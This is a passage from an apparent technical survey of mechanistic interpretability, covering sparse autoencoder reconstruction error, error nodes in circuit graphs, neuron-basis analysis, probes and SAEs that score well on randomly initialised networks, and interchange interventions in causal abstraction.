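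Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments show that steering along a straight line can fail when a concept's representation is curved. They steered with differences between average activations rather than SAE latents, so their results make Bhalla and colleagues' explanation plausible but don't test it.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether groups of directions carry information that a few single latents lack. They trained an SAE variant on GPT-2 in which each unit is a group of six directions. For ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and countries, they predicted the specific member from the activations of one group. Accuracy averaged 86.2%, against 68.9% for up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE may scatter the remaining information across other latents, but the comparison did not include a probe on the whole dictionary. Grouping did not make the directions easier to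 describe, as automatic descriptions predicted activity slightly less well for groups (83.2%) than for single latents (86.3% to 88.4%).

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) confirms that block-sparse models can recover a manifold as a single block, but features still split across several blocks, even in data without correlations between features. Models with blocks of different sizes also fail, because features settle into blocks of the wrong size early in training. Some of the fragmentation in SAEs may therefore come from how they are trained, and would remain even if every unit had enough dimensions for its concept.

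## What a sparse autoencoder leaves in its reconstruction error

The 24 latents for the hours of the day had accurate labels, although single directions were the wrong form for a circle. To see what an SAE fails to express, a researcher has to look at the error vector, the difference between an activation and its reconstruction:

$$e(x) = x - \hat{x}$$

Explained variance summarizes an SAE's error vectors using only their average squared length. The vectors also show which inputs the SAE reconstructs poorly, and in which directions. They contain only what the SAE fails to reconstruct, so a concept that it reconstructs well but spreads across many latents leaves almost no error.

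### A dictionary that is too small or has the wrong form

Suppose that every activation $x$ is a sum of features along orthogonal directions, and that the dictionary has room for only the most common features. The reconstruction error $e(x)$ is then the sum of the missing features. Projecting $x$ onto their directions gives exactly this sum, so a linear regression from $x$ to $e(x)$ has an $R^2$ of 1.

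By contrast, when $n$ evenly spaced latents cover the circle, one active at a time, the best linear prediction of the error is a scaled-down copy of $x$. Its $R^2$ equals the fraction of variance the autoencoder leaves unexplained, which is 18% for four latents and 0.6% for 24. The error reverses direction within each latent's range, and no linear function of $x$ can match 24 such reversals.

Linear error is therefore only a rough sign that the dictionary is too small, and non-linear error only a rough sign that the SAE has the wrong form. A dense signal that fills hundreds of dimensions on every input does not suit a sparse sum, but a projection could still predict it linearly. An SAE of the right form can also produce non-linear error by giving its latents the wrong activations. Non-linear error need not be permanent either, since on the circle it shrinks towards zero as the number of latents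 grows. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise treats predictable structure in the error and a floor under the error as different properties.

### Splitting the error of real SAEs

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this regression on 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Apart from a constant, they split each error into two parts,

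$$e(x) = Bx + r(x)$$

where the matrix $B$ is the best linear predictor and $r(x)$ is the non-linear remainder. They fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

The linear part of the error, $Bx$, accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. Some of this could be shrinkage, because the Gemma SAEs' reconstructions were about 10% too short. But pure shrinkage would make $Bx$ point in the same direction as $x$, and the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

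In the middle layers of the Gemma models, wider dictionaries had less linear error, as expected if that error consists largely of missing features. The non-linear error stayed at roughly the same share of the activations' variance across dictionaries of very different sizes when the number of active latents was held fixed. At some other layers it fell a little with width, though there were few SAEs to compare. Allowing more active latents reduced the non-linear error. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

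Engels and colleagues tested whether the linear and non-linear parts of the error differ in kind. They took an SAE with about 16,000 latents, for which the two parts were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the linear part, which is supposedly learnable, still left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the non-linear part. Automatic descriptions of the latents were also about five points more accurate for the linear part. Both differences are in the expected direction but small.

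The researchers suspect that most of the non-linear error arises because the SAE imperfectly estimates the features it has learned. To test whether the encoder was the cause, they kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best activations. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the non-linear part hardly changed. The cause may therefore be the directions in the dictionary or the sparse sum itself.

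Missing features alone can also make the error look non-linear. In one synthetic test, Engels and colleagues summed random directions from a set of 100,000 in a 4,000-dimensional space, leaving some out to imitate a small dictionary. The linear prediction should have recovered everything missing, but it did not, because so many directions inevitably overlap and a linear map cannot separate the missing ones from the rest. The split worked much better on data built from a real SAE's latents, where the estimates of dense and SAE-made error correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise the researchers had added. The split's reliability therefore depends on how closely real features resemble SAE latents.

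*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis with SAEs trained only on clinical text. Their errors were smaller than those of the general-purpose Gemma SAEs, and a larger share of the error was non-linear. This supports the view that linear error comes mostly from limited capacity, since a dictionary that covers one subject has room for more of that subject's features. The result doesn't show what the non-linear error consists of.

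### High explained variance without the deciding feature

Suppose an activation has 20 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1. The last one, $u$, is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network answers "yes" if $u$ is positive and "no" otherwise. An SAE that reproduces the first 19 coordinates perfectly and always sets $u$ to 0 has an explained variance of 95%. But if the researcher replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, the network always answers "no", which changes its answer on half of the inputs.

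Rare features are even easier to lose. Let $u$ be 3 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and suppose the network refuses a request whenever $u$ is above 1. The variance of $u$ is now about 0.09, so the same SAE explains 99.5% of the total variance. When the network runs on the SAE's reconstruction, it never refuses, but its output still matches the original on 99% of inputs.

SAEs do lose features like this in synthetic data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four types of SAE on sums of 3,200 known directions. When all directions were equally common, TopK found nearly all of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance, and one of these, BatchTopK, closely matched only three directions. When some directions were much more common than others, TopK found 43% and the other types found 7% to 9%, and the matches were almost all among the most common directions.

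Engels and colleagues tested what the reconstruction error contains more directly by running the language model on the reconstruction and measuring how much its loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rose. They then added back one part of the reconstruction error at a time. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have reduced it slightly more for its size. Leaving out the non-linear part therefore makes the model's predictions worse, at least at the layer they tested.

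Researchers have disagreed about whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) errors do unusual damage. Gurnee found in 2024 that these errors raised the model's loss more than random changes of the same length. In follow-up work, the difference disappeared when the comparison changes pointed from one real activation toward another instead of in a random direction. The model seems to be more sensitive to changes that resemble real differences between inputs, and SAE errors are changes of that kind.

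The loss is still an average, so it would rise sharply in the yes-or-no example but hardly at all if only the rare refusals disappeared. Anyone explaining refusals should therefore measure the reconstruction's effect on prompts that the original model refuses.

### Error nodes in circuit graphs

Many researchers who trace how latents affect each other and the output include the error as an extra node, because later layers use it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes how Marks and colleagues did this for Pythia-70M, a small language model, on the task of matching verbs to their subjects. About 100 latents explained most of the behaviour. But removing the error nodes from the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted the model, so the circuit depended on a part that nobody had interpreted. The smaller circuits that the researchers did interpret retained only 21%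 of the behaviour.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made error nodes a standard part of their graphs. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of an MLP, the block in each layer that contains the neurons, from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can also help predict the MLP outputs of all later layers. When they replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder's predictions, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

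To study a single prompt, the researchers freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and add the reconstruction error back at every token and layer. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original. The correction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence of how good the explanation is. In the same way, a straight line matches a parabola at any point where its error is added back. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to it.

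In the graph, error nodes send influence to other nodes but receive none, so any path traced back to one ends there. Two scores measure how much influence comes from them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines both for selected groups of latents, and the same idea applies to the whole graph. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through latents. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' incoming influence that does not come from errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. Ameisen and colleagues report these averages for transcoders with 10 million latents:

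| | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 steps |
| One transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 steps |

The two methods have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores, and path length can explain most of the difference. If 80% of the influence at every step comes from non-error nodes, the share that avoids error nodes over 2.3 steps is $0.80^{2.3}$, or about 0.60. For the per-layer transcoders, the same calculation gives $0.78^{3.7}$, or about 0.40. Both results are close to the reported scores. A modest error at each step can therefore account for most of the influence along a long path.

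The graphs that readers see also leave out many latents. In one example about an acronym, the default pruning reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

When much of the influence comes from error nodes, the latents do not account for the output, but the missing part may still be important and may still use a linear code. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a badly misspelled request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the misspelled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder may have lacked suitable latents because the prompt was unlike ordinary text.

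Having few error nodes does not confirm a mechanism either. The researchers also changed activations in both the corrected model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew over later layers.

### Larger units and single neurons

Wider dictionaries mostly reduce the linear part of the error, so researchers have also tried other forms of dictionary, such as the block-sparse models in the previous section. These could reconstruct the circle exactly with a single two-dimensional unit. If curved features caused most of the non-linear error in language models, such units should reduce it at the same level of sparsity. Engels and colleagues did not test this, and the fact that non-linear error persists in wide dictionaries does not show that curvature is the cause.

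Another option is to use the model's own neurons. Each neuron in an MLP adds its activation times a fixed vector to the model's main stream, so the neurons together reproduce the MLP's contribution exactly, with no reconstruction error. Researchers had turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using the verb task in Llama 3.1 8B. Setting all but about 200 neurons to their average values left the model's preference for the correct verb form almost intact, while setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. SAE circuits were no smaller for the same accuracy, even though they could include the error as a node.

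Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP's outputs, which already mix the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller. To close the rest of the gap with SAEs, they also needed a better method for estimating each neuron's influence.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers should study the network itself instead of a second model trained to imitate it. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% of cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. One neuron that first responded to "iy" came to respond during training to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which Cammarata counts as a natural extension.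 The percentages depend on such judgements and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has inputs that look unrelated but the same output, because it adds "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as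 well as trained methods.

Using neurons removes the reconstruction error, but people's descriptions of the model still don't fully match it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its groups of neurons, called experts. They disabled a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from a written description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The remaining 27% is also a kind of error, but a graph of neurons that reproduces the MLPs exactly would not show it.

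An exact explanation can also be too long. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons on each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same loss limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token, which is far too many for anyone to follow, however clear each one is. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 because they were explaining a choice between two verb forms, whereas the loss limit covers everything the model predicts.

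## Probes and sparse autoencoders that score well on untrained networks

An untrained network has random weights and has learned no mechanism, but it still turns each input into activations, so a researcher can fit a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to them and compute the usual scores. Suppose a probe predicts a variable with 80% accuracy from a trained network's activations and 79% from those of a copy with random weights. The trained network's activations do contain information about the variable, but the 80% accuracy is almost no evidence that training put it there.

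A method can also score higher on a trained network than on an untrained one while making a wrong assumption about how the trained network represents information. Linear probes for the colour of Othello discs scored higher on the trained network, even though that network linearly represented whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, not its colour.

### Sentiment in a randomised BERT

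*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example using BERT, a 2018 language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with sentiment at the 5% level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, and they do not expect the correlations to survive a correction, but correcting would not change the probe's accuracy.

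The probe probably succeeds because the randomised BERT still gives each word its own fixed vector. The average of these vectors over a sentence therefore depends on which words the sentence contains, and the probe can learn from its labels that sentences with "terrible" tend to be negative.

In a larger test, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 sentences, using the pretrained BERT and 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the pretrained model did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random copies, although the gap grew in later layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the individual words and remains after passing through random layers.

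Another test used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer, gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. The researchers kept these trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, which lowered $R^2$ to about 0.38 by the last layer. With the trained layers, the final $R^2$ was somewhat higher than 0.38, and the difference was highly significant. This comparison measures what the trained layers add to the embeddings, whereas randomising the whole model measures what training as a whole adds.

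### Why random layers make variables readable

A random, untrained layer can also make a variable linearly readable when it wasn't before. In the XOR example, a linear probe on two neurons could do no better than predict one half on every input. If the two neurons feed into a random layer with a few dozen ReLU units, each unit computes a different weighted sum of them and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Some weighted combination of these units will almost certainly equal the XOR.

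Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove a general version of this, building on work on random features from 2007. Let $\psi_\omega(x)$ be the output of a unit with random parameters $\omega$, and let its absolute value never exceed $K$. Suppose that the target variable $z$ is a weighted average of such units over all possible parameters:

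$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)^2\big] \le R^2$$

A real layer has only $d$ units, with parameters $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_d$. A linear probe can weight them so that its output is

$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x)$$

Every term has the correct mean, $z(x)$, so the expected squared error is the variance of an average of $d$ independent terms, which is at most $K^2R^2/d$. For example, if $K = 1$ and $R^2 = 10$, the expected squared error with 1,000 random units is at most 0.01.

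The number $R$ measures how hard it is to build the target out of these units. It is usually small for variables that change smoothly with the input, so a layer of ordinary width is enough, but it would be enormous for something like the parity of 40 bits. The proof shows that good weights exist, but not that training a probe on a limited number of examples will find them.

### The variable's share of the activation variance

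A probe can read a variable perfectly whether that variable dominates the activations or is one of many things readable from them. To distinguish these cases, Kutluozen and colleagues also run the regression in reverse, predicting the activations from the variables. The reverse $R^2$ is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the variables reproduces. Suppose two coordinates of an activation vector equal the two variables of interest, the other 98 are unrelated to them, and all 100 have the same variance. The forward $R^2$ is then 1 and the reverse $R^2$ is 0.02.

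They tested this in a simulation with two variables spread evenly over a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions turned the two numbers into an input, and a small ReLU network processed it. Some networks kept their random weights, and others learned to make the two variables linearly readable. With 1,024 units, the results were:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
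| Trained | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |

About 100 random units were already enough for a forward $R^2$ close to 1. Reading a variable from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty on large weights favours networks in which the variables account for more of the variance.

The researchers then applied both measures to DINOv3, an image model from Meta. They drew cartoon scenes of four people and two animals, with 10,000 images in each of two visual styles. They then predicted the 12 numbers that give the positions of the six figures. On the model's summary vector for each image, the forward $R^2$ was 0.91 for the trained model and 0.66 for a copy with random weights. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random copy, a much larger ratio.

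Even 0.18 is more substantial than it looks, because twelve variables can fill at most 12 dimensions, so their share of the variance cannot exceed that of the 12 largest principal components. In one of the two styles, this limit was 61%, and the positions accounted for 35% of the attainable variance in the trained model and 5% in the random one.

The random copy's forward score depended heavily on the penalty applied to the probe's weights. Kutluozen and colleagues first used the same penalty for both models, and the random copy scored only 0.33. The untrained models' activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained models', so their probes needed larger weights and were penalized more. Tuning the penalty for each model doubled the random copy's score. A poorly chosen penalty can therefore greatly understate how well a probe can do on an untrained network.

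The reverse measure doesn't always favour the trained network. On two standard image collections, DINOv3 had a higher forward $R^2$ than its random copy (0.42 against 0.16 on dSprites, and 0.85 against 0.61 on MPI3D) but a lower reverse $R^2$. On these images, the random copy's activations varied along only a few directions, so a few variables could account for much of the variance. The result also depended on how properties such as shape and angle were converted into numbers.

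A variable can also be important when it accounts for only a small share of the variance. In the refusal example from the previous section, the feature that decided the output made up about 0.5% of the variance. The measure is also linear, so it gives a low score to a variable that a network stores faithfully along a curve, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge. The measure can show that a variable dominates the activations linearly, which is a stronger claim than most probing studies need to make.

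### Sparse autoencoders on randomised Pythia models

SAEs have no labels to learn from, so one might expect them to find little in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on five versions of each model:

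- the normal trained model;
- a copy with all weights drawn at random, with the same mean and variance as in each trained weight matrix;
- a copy that kept the trained embeddings and had random weights everywhere else;
- the model as it was before the first step of training;
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

The researchers scored 100 latents from each SAE. For each latent, they had a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a description based on the text that activated the latent most. They then gave the same model passages with highlighted tokens and had it use the description to judge whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that activated the latent.

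For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained model and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised versions. The gap in description scores was clearer for the smallest model and narrowed as model size increased.

The control shows why random networks score so well. In a randomised model, the token "tasks" still has the same embedding every time it appears, so it produces similar activations and an SAE can assign a latent to it. In the control, the same token is represented differently each time, so the SAE has no consistent pattern to find. For one latent from layer 24 of a randomised model, "tasks" was the active token in all of the top examples. The automatic description began "nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs". This reads like a concept the model has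 learned, and it would score well because predicting that the latent is active on "tasks" is usually correct.

To separate such latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If token $t$ accounts for a share $p_t$ of the latent's total activation on its top examples, the entropy is

$$-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Entropy is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token and grows as the activation spreads across more tokens. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it stayed lower, so their latents remained tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained version of Pythia-6.9B had latents with both high entropy and an accurate description. High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, because the noise control's latents also had it.

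Description scores were also a poor guide to SAE quality. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active latents reconstructed the activations much worse than standard SAEs, but their descriptions scored about the same.

### Structure that random networks keep

One reply to these results is that the SAEs may be describing the random networks correctly. Language is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of all possible words and topics. If an input $x = Dz$ is a sum of a few active features in $z$, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The result contains the same few features along new directions, so an SAE that finds them has described the activations correctly.

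Random networks may even create sparse structure. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues compared two kinds of input: sums of a few features, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. SAEs needed much denser activations to reconstruct the noise than the sums, but this difference nearly disappeared after both had passed through a small random network. The researchers leave open whether the results on Pythia come from structure that random networks preserve or structure that they create.

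Earlier studies support the idea that much of the structure comes from the input. One found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful features from a trained chess model than from a random one. A concept such as a knight fork has no token of its own, so a random network cannot get it directly from the input as it does a word. Another study found a clear gap in description scores between trained and random language models, but it used single-layer transformers, so its result is consistent with the gap in the smallest Pythia model.

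The reply supports treating the SAE as a description of activations. But a good score still does not show that the network learned a computation, because even on the reply's account, inherited structure can produce the same score.

### Dictionaries that stay close to random

Heap and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on random networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports the reverse experiment, in which the network is trained and part of the SAE stays random. It compares a normal SAE with three restricted ones on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 73,728 latents with about 160 active at a time. The first restricted SAE had fixed random directions, so only its encoder could learn. The second had a fixed random encoder and could learn only its directions and activation thresholds. In the third, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random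 starting point.

The idea for the third came from watching an SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, the SAE's explained variance had reached 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most of its directions were still near their starting values.

Besides measuring explained variance, the researchers ran three common tests. To test interpretability, they had a language model describe a latent and then use the description to sort 50 texts that activated it from 50 that did not. For sparse probing, they picked the latent that best matched a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and tried to predict the concept from that latent alone. For causal editing, they swapped latent values between words, for instance from "Tokyo" into "Paris", to change the country the model named without changing the language.

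The paper compares the best restricted SAE on each test with the normal one. Interpretability was 0.87 against 0.90, sparse probing 0.69 against 0.72, causal editing 0.73 against 0.72, and explained variance 0.79 against 0.85. These figures come from more than one restricted SAE, and the full results for one common design, BatchTopK, are more mixed:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
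|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted SAE comes close to the normal SAEs on every test. Fixed random directions do well at probing but badly at editing. The editing score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same, so an edit with no effect scores about 0.5, and a score of 0.55 is barely better. In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the normal SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the editing test could hardly distinguish between SAEs there.

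Across both models, the normal SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The results are therefore close but not equal, and the gaps are small given that the normal SAEs were compared with directions that are partly or wholly random.

The SAE with directions near their random start is also less random than it sounds. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The researchers calculate that a given feature almost certainly lies outside the permitted range of all 73,728 starting points, but a latent can still move far enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it. With a stricter minimum cosine of 0.95, which allows a perpendicular component of only 0.31, explained variance fell to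 0.69 and the editing score fell to 0.68, so most of the editing score remained even when the directions could barely move.

The size of the dictionary partly explains these scores. With so many latents, one will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the probing test picks the best one. The encoder was also trained in two of the three restricted SAEs, and the underlying network had been trained, so the concepts were present in its activations. The experiment therefore shows that good scores are weak evidence that individual SAE directions match the ones the network uses. It doesn't suggest that Gemma's activations lack structure.

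### A failed search in data of the right form

Random directions can score well on a real network, where nobody knows the true features. SAEs can also score well with wrong features even when the data have exactly the form that SAEs assume, as in the same paper's synthetic test from the previous section. The activations in that test had 100 dimensions, and the researchers gave each SAE the correct number of latents (3,200) and of active latents (20). When some true directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions.

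This is an estimation failure rather than misspecification, because the SAEs could have learned the true dictionary but training did not find it. TopK did find nearly all the directions in the easier version of the test, where all directions were equally common, which supports this diagnosis. The researchers attribute TopK's success there to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

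The encoder's form is slightly wrong. It has to estimate 3,200 activations from 100 numbers in one linear step, and because the directions overlap, the other active features add interference of nearly half a feature's typical strength to each estimate. Some reconstruction error would therefore remain even with the true dictionary. But TopK's success shows that the directions could still be learned.

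Explained variance can be similar whether an explanation has the wrong form or has the right form but the wrong directions. In the circle example, four latents with one active at a time explained 82% of the variance and missed the rest because single directions were the wrong form. In the synthetic test, single directions were the right form, but the SAEs explained 71% of the variance with mostly wrong ones. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell whether to change the form of the explanation or improve the training.

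On a more realistic synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK with 20 active latents explained 90% of the variance, and the average cosine between a true direction and its closest latent was 0.64. BatchTopK with 100 active latents explained 89%, but its average cosine was only 0.49. TopK did not have this advantage on Gemma, where its restricted versions also scored close to the normal one.

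### What the scores can support

A second reply is that nobody should have treated these scores as proof. Heap and colleagues call them useful but insufficient, and say that SAEs may well capture things in trained models that random models lack. The frozen-dictionary paper likewise presents its results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

That is a fair reading of the results, but it weakens the case for using these scores to choose between SAE designs, or for presenting high scores as evidence that an SAE found the model's true features, as many researchers have. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training the three restricted versions alongside any new design, on the same data and with several random seeds, and reporting the gap on each test separately. This takes considerable compute, since each SAE in the study took about 12 hours on one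 GPU, but the result is much easier to interpret than a score of 0.90 on its own.

### False discoveries among individual latents

Average scores do not show which latents to trust, and in a dictionary of 32,768, many will correlate with sentiment by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the latents selected.

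Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through Pythia-70M and kept the 512 most active latents from one layer. For each latent, the method generates an artificial copy, the knockoff, without using the sentiment labels. The knockoffs have the same correlations with each other and with the other latents as the originals have. A classifier then predicts the sentiment from all 1,024 variables, and each latent $j$ gets the statistic

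$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight on the latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight on its knockoff. If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, its knockoff is equally likely to get the larger weight, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with $W_j \le -t$ therefore estimates how many useless latents have $W_j \ge t$. The method takes the smallest threshold $t$ for which

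$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

In this case the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents passed. At a false discovery rate of 10%, we expect at most about 13 of those to be false positives.

The guarantee requires knowing how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated them with a Gaussian, which is a poor match for activations that are never negative and usually zero, so the real error rate could be higher. The paper also goes too far in describing the 383 rejected latents as noise or spurious correlations. A latent for programming languages could be genuine but unrelated to film reviews. A latent can also fail because another one carries the same information.

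The knockoff method tests only whether a latent is linked to the label. A latent for the word "terrible" in an untrained network should pass, because it really is linked to sentiment. Knockoffs reduce estimation error, but they don't show that training created the latent or that the network uses it.

### From activations to effects on the output

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examine whether the latents that researchers select from activations also affect the output. When they gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that a standard selection method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much.

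They prove that no score based only on observed activations and outputs can settle the matter in general. Suppose some coordinate $u$ of the activations is 0 on every prompt in a study. Two networks with outputs $F$ and $F + 100u$ would then behave identically on all the prompts, and every correlation and probe weight would be the same for both. But if an intervention set $u$ to 1 in both networks, their outputs would differ by 100. Interventions often push activations in directions like this. In the experiments, which compared groups of up to 11 similar prompts, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the variation that the prompts in a group produced.

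Access to the network's gradients solves much of the problem. If an intervention changes the activations $H$ by $\Delta(H)$, its average effect on the output $F$ is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\mathsf T}\, \nabla F(H)\big]$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared its predictions with the effects of actually removing single latents, in four combinations of model and SAE. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases. Linear probes did so in 17% to 35%, which is worse than random guessing. One likely reason is that the probes read only the last token, so they predict no change for a latent active only on earlier tokens.

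An effect on the output does not prove that the network learned a mechanism, because removing a latent from a random network also changes its output. The evidence is stronger when the intervention targets an ability that an untrained network lacks, such as naming the language of Turkey. Even then, its strength depends on how freely the researcher can choose what to change, because with a flexible enough alignment map, interventions can make a random network appear to implement an algorithm.

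## Causal abstraction with an incomplete high-level algorithm

Intervening on one variable can show that a network's output depends on it. Causal abstraction tests a whole hypothesized algorithm by checking that swapping the values of its variables has the predicted effects in the network. An algorithm that omits most of the steps can still predict these effects fairly well. On a small logic task, an algorithm with no intermediate steps predicted the result of about 78% of the swaps.

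### Swapping part of a network's state

In these swaps, called interchange interventions, the researcher copies some of the activations from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network how much depends on what one copies. The network computes "$p$ and $q$", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two neurons hold

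$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q$$

and it answers "true" if their sum is above 1.8, which happens only when $p$ and $q$ are both 1. Suppose a researcher guesses that the first neuron stores $p$. The base is $p = 0$, $q = 1$, and the source is $p = 1$, $q = 1$. In the algorithm, $p$ becomes 1 and the answer becomes "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 and $h_2$ stays at 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the answer is still "false". The other 15 combinations of base and source all work, so this alignment has an IIA of 94%, although neither neuron stores $p$.

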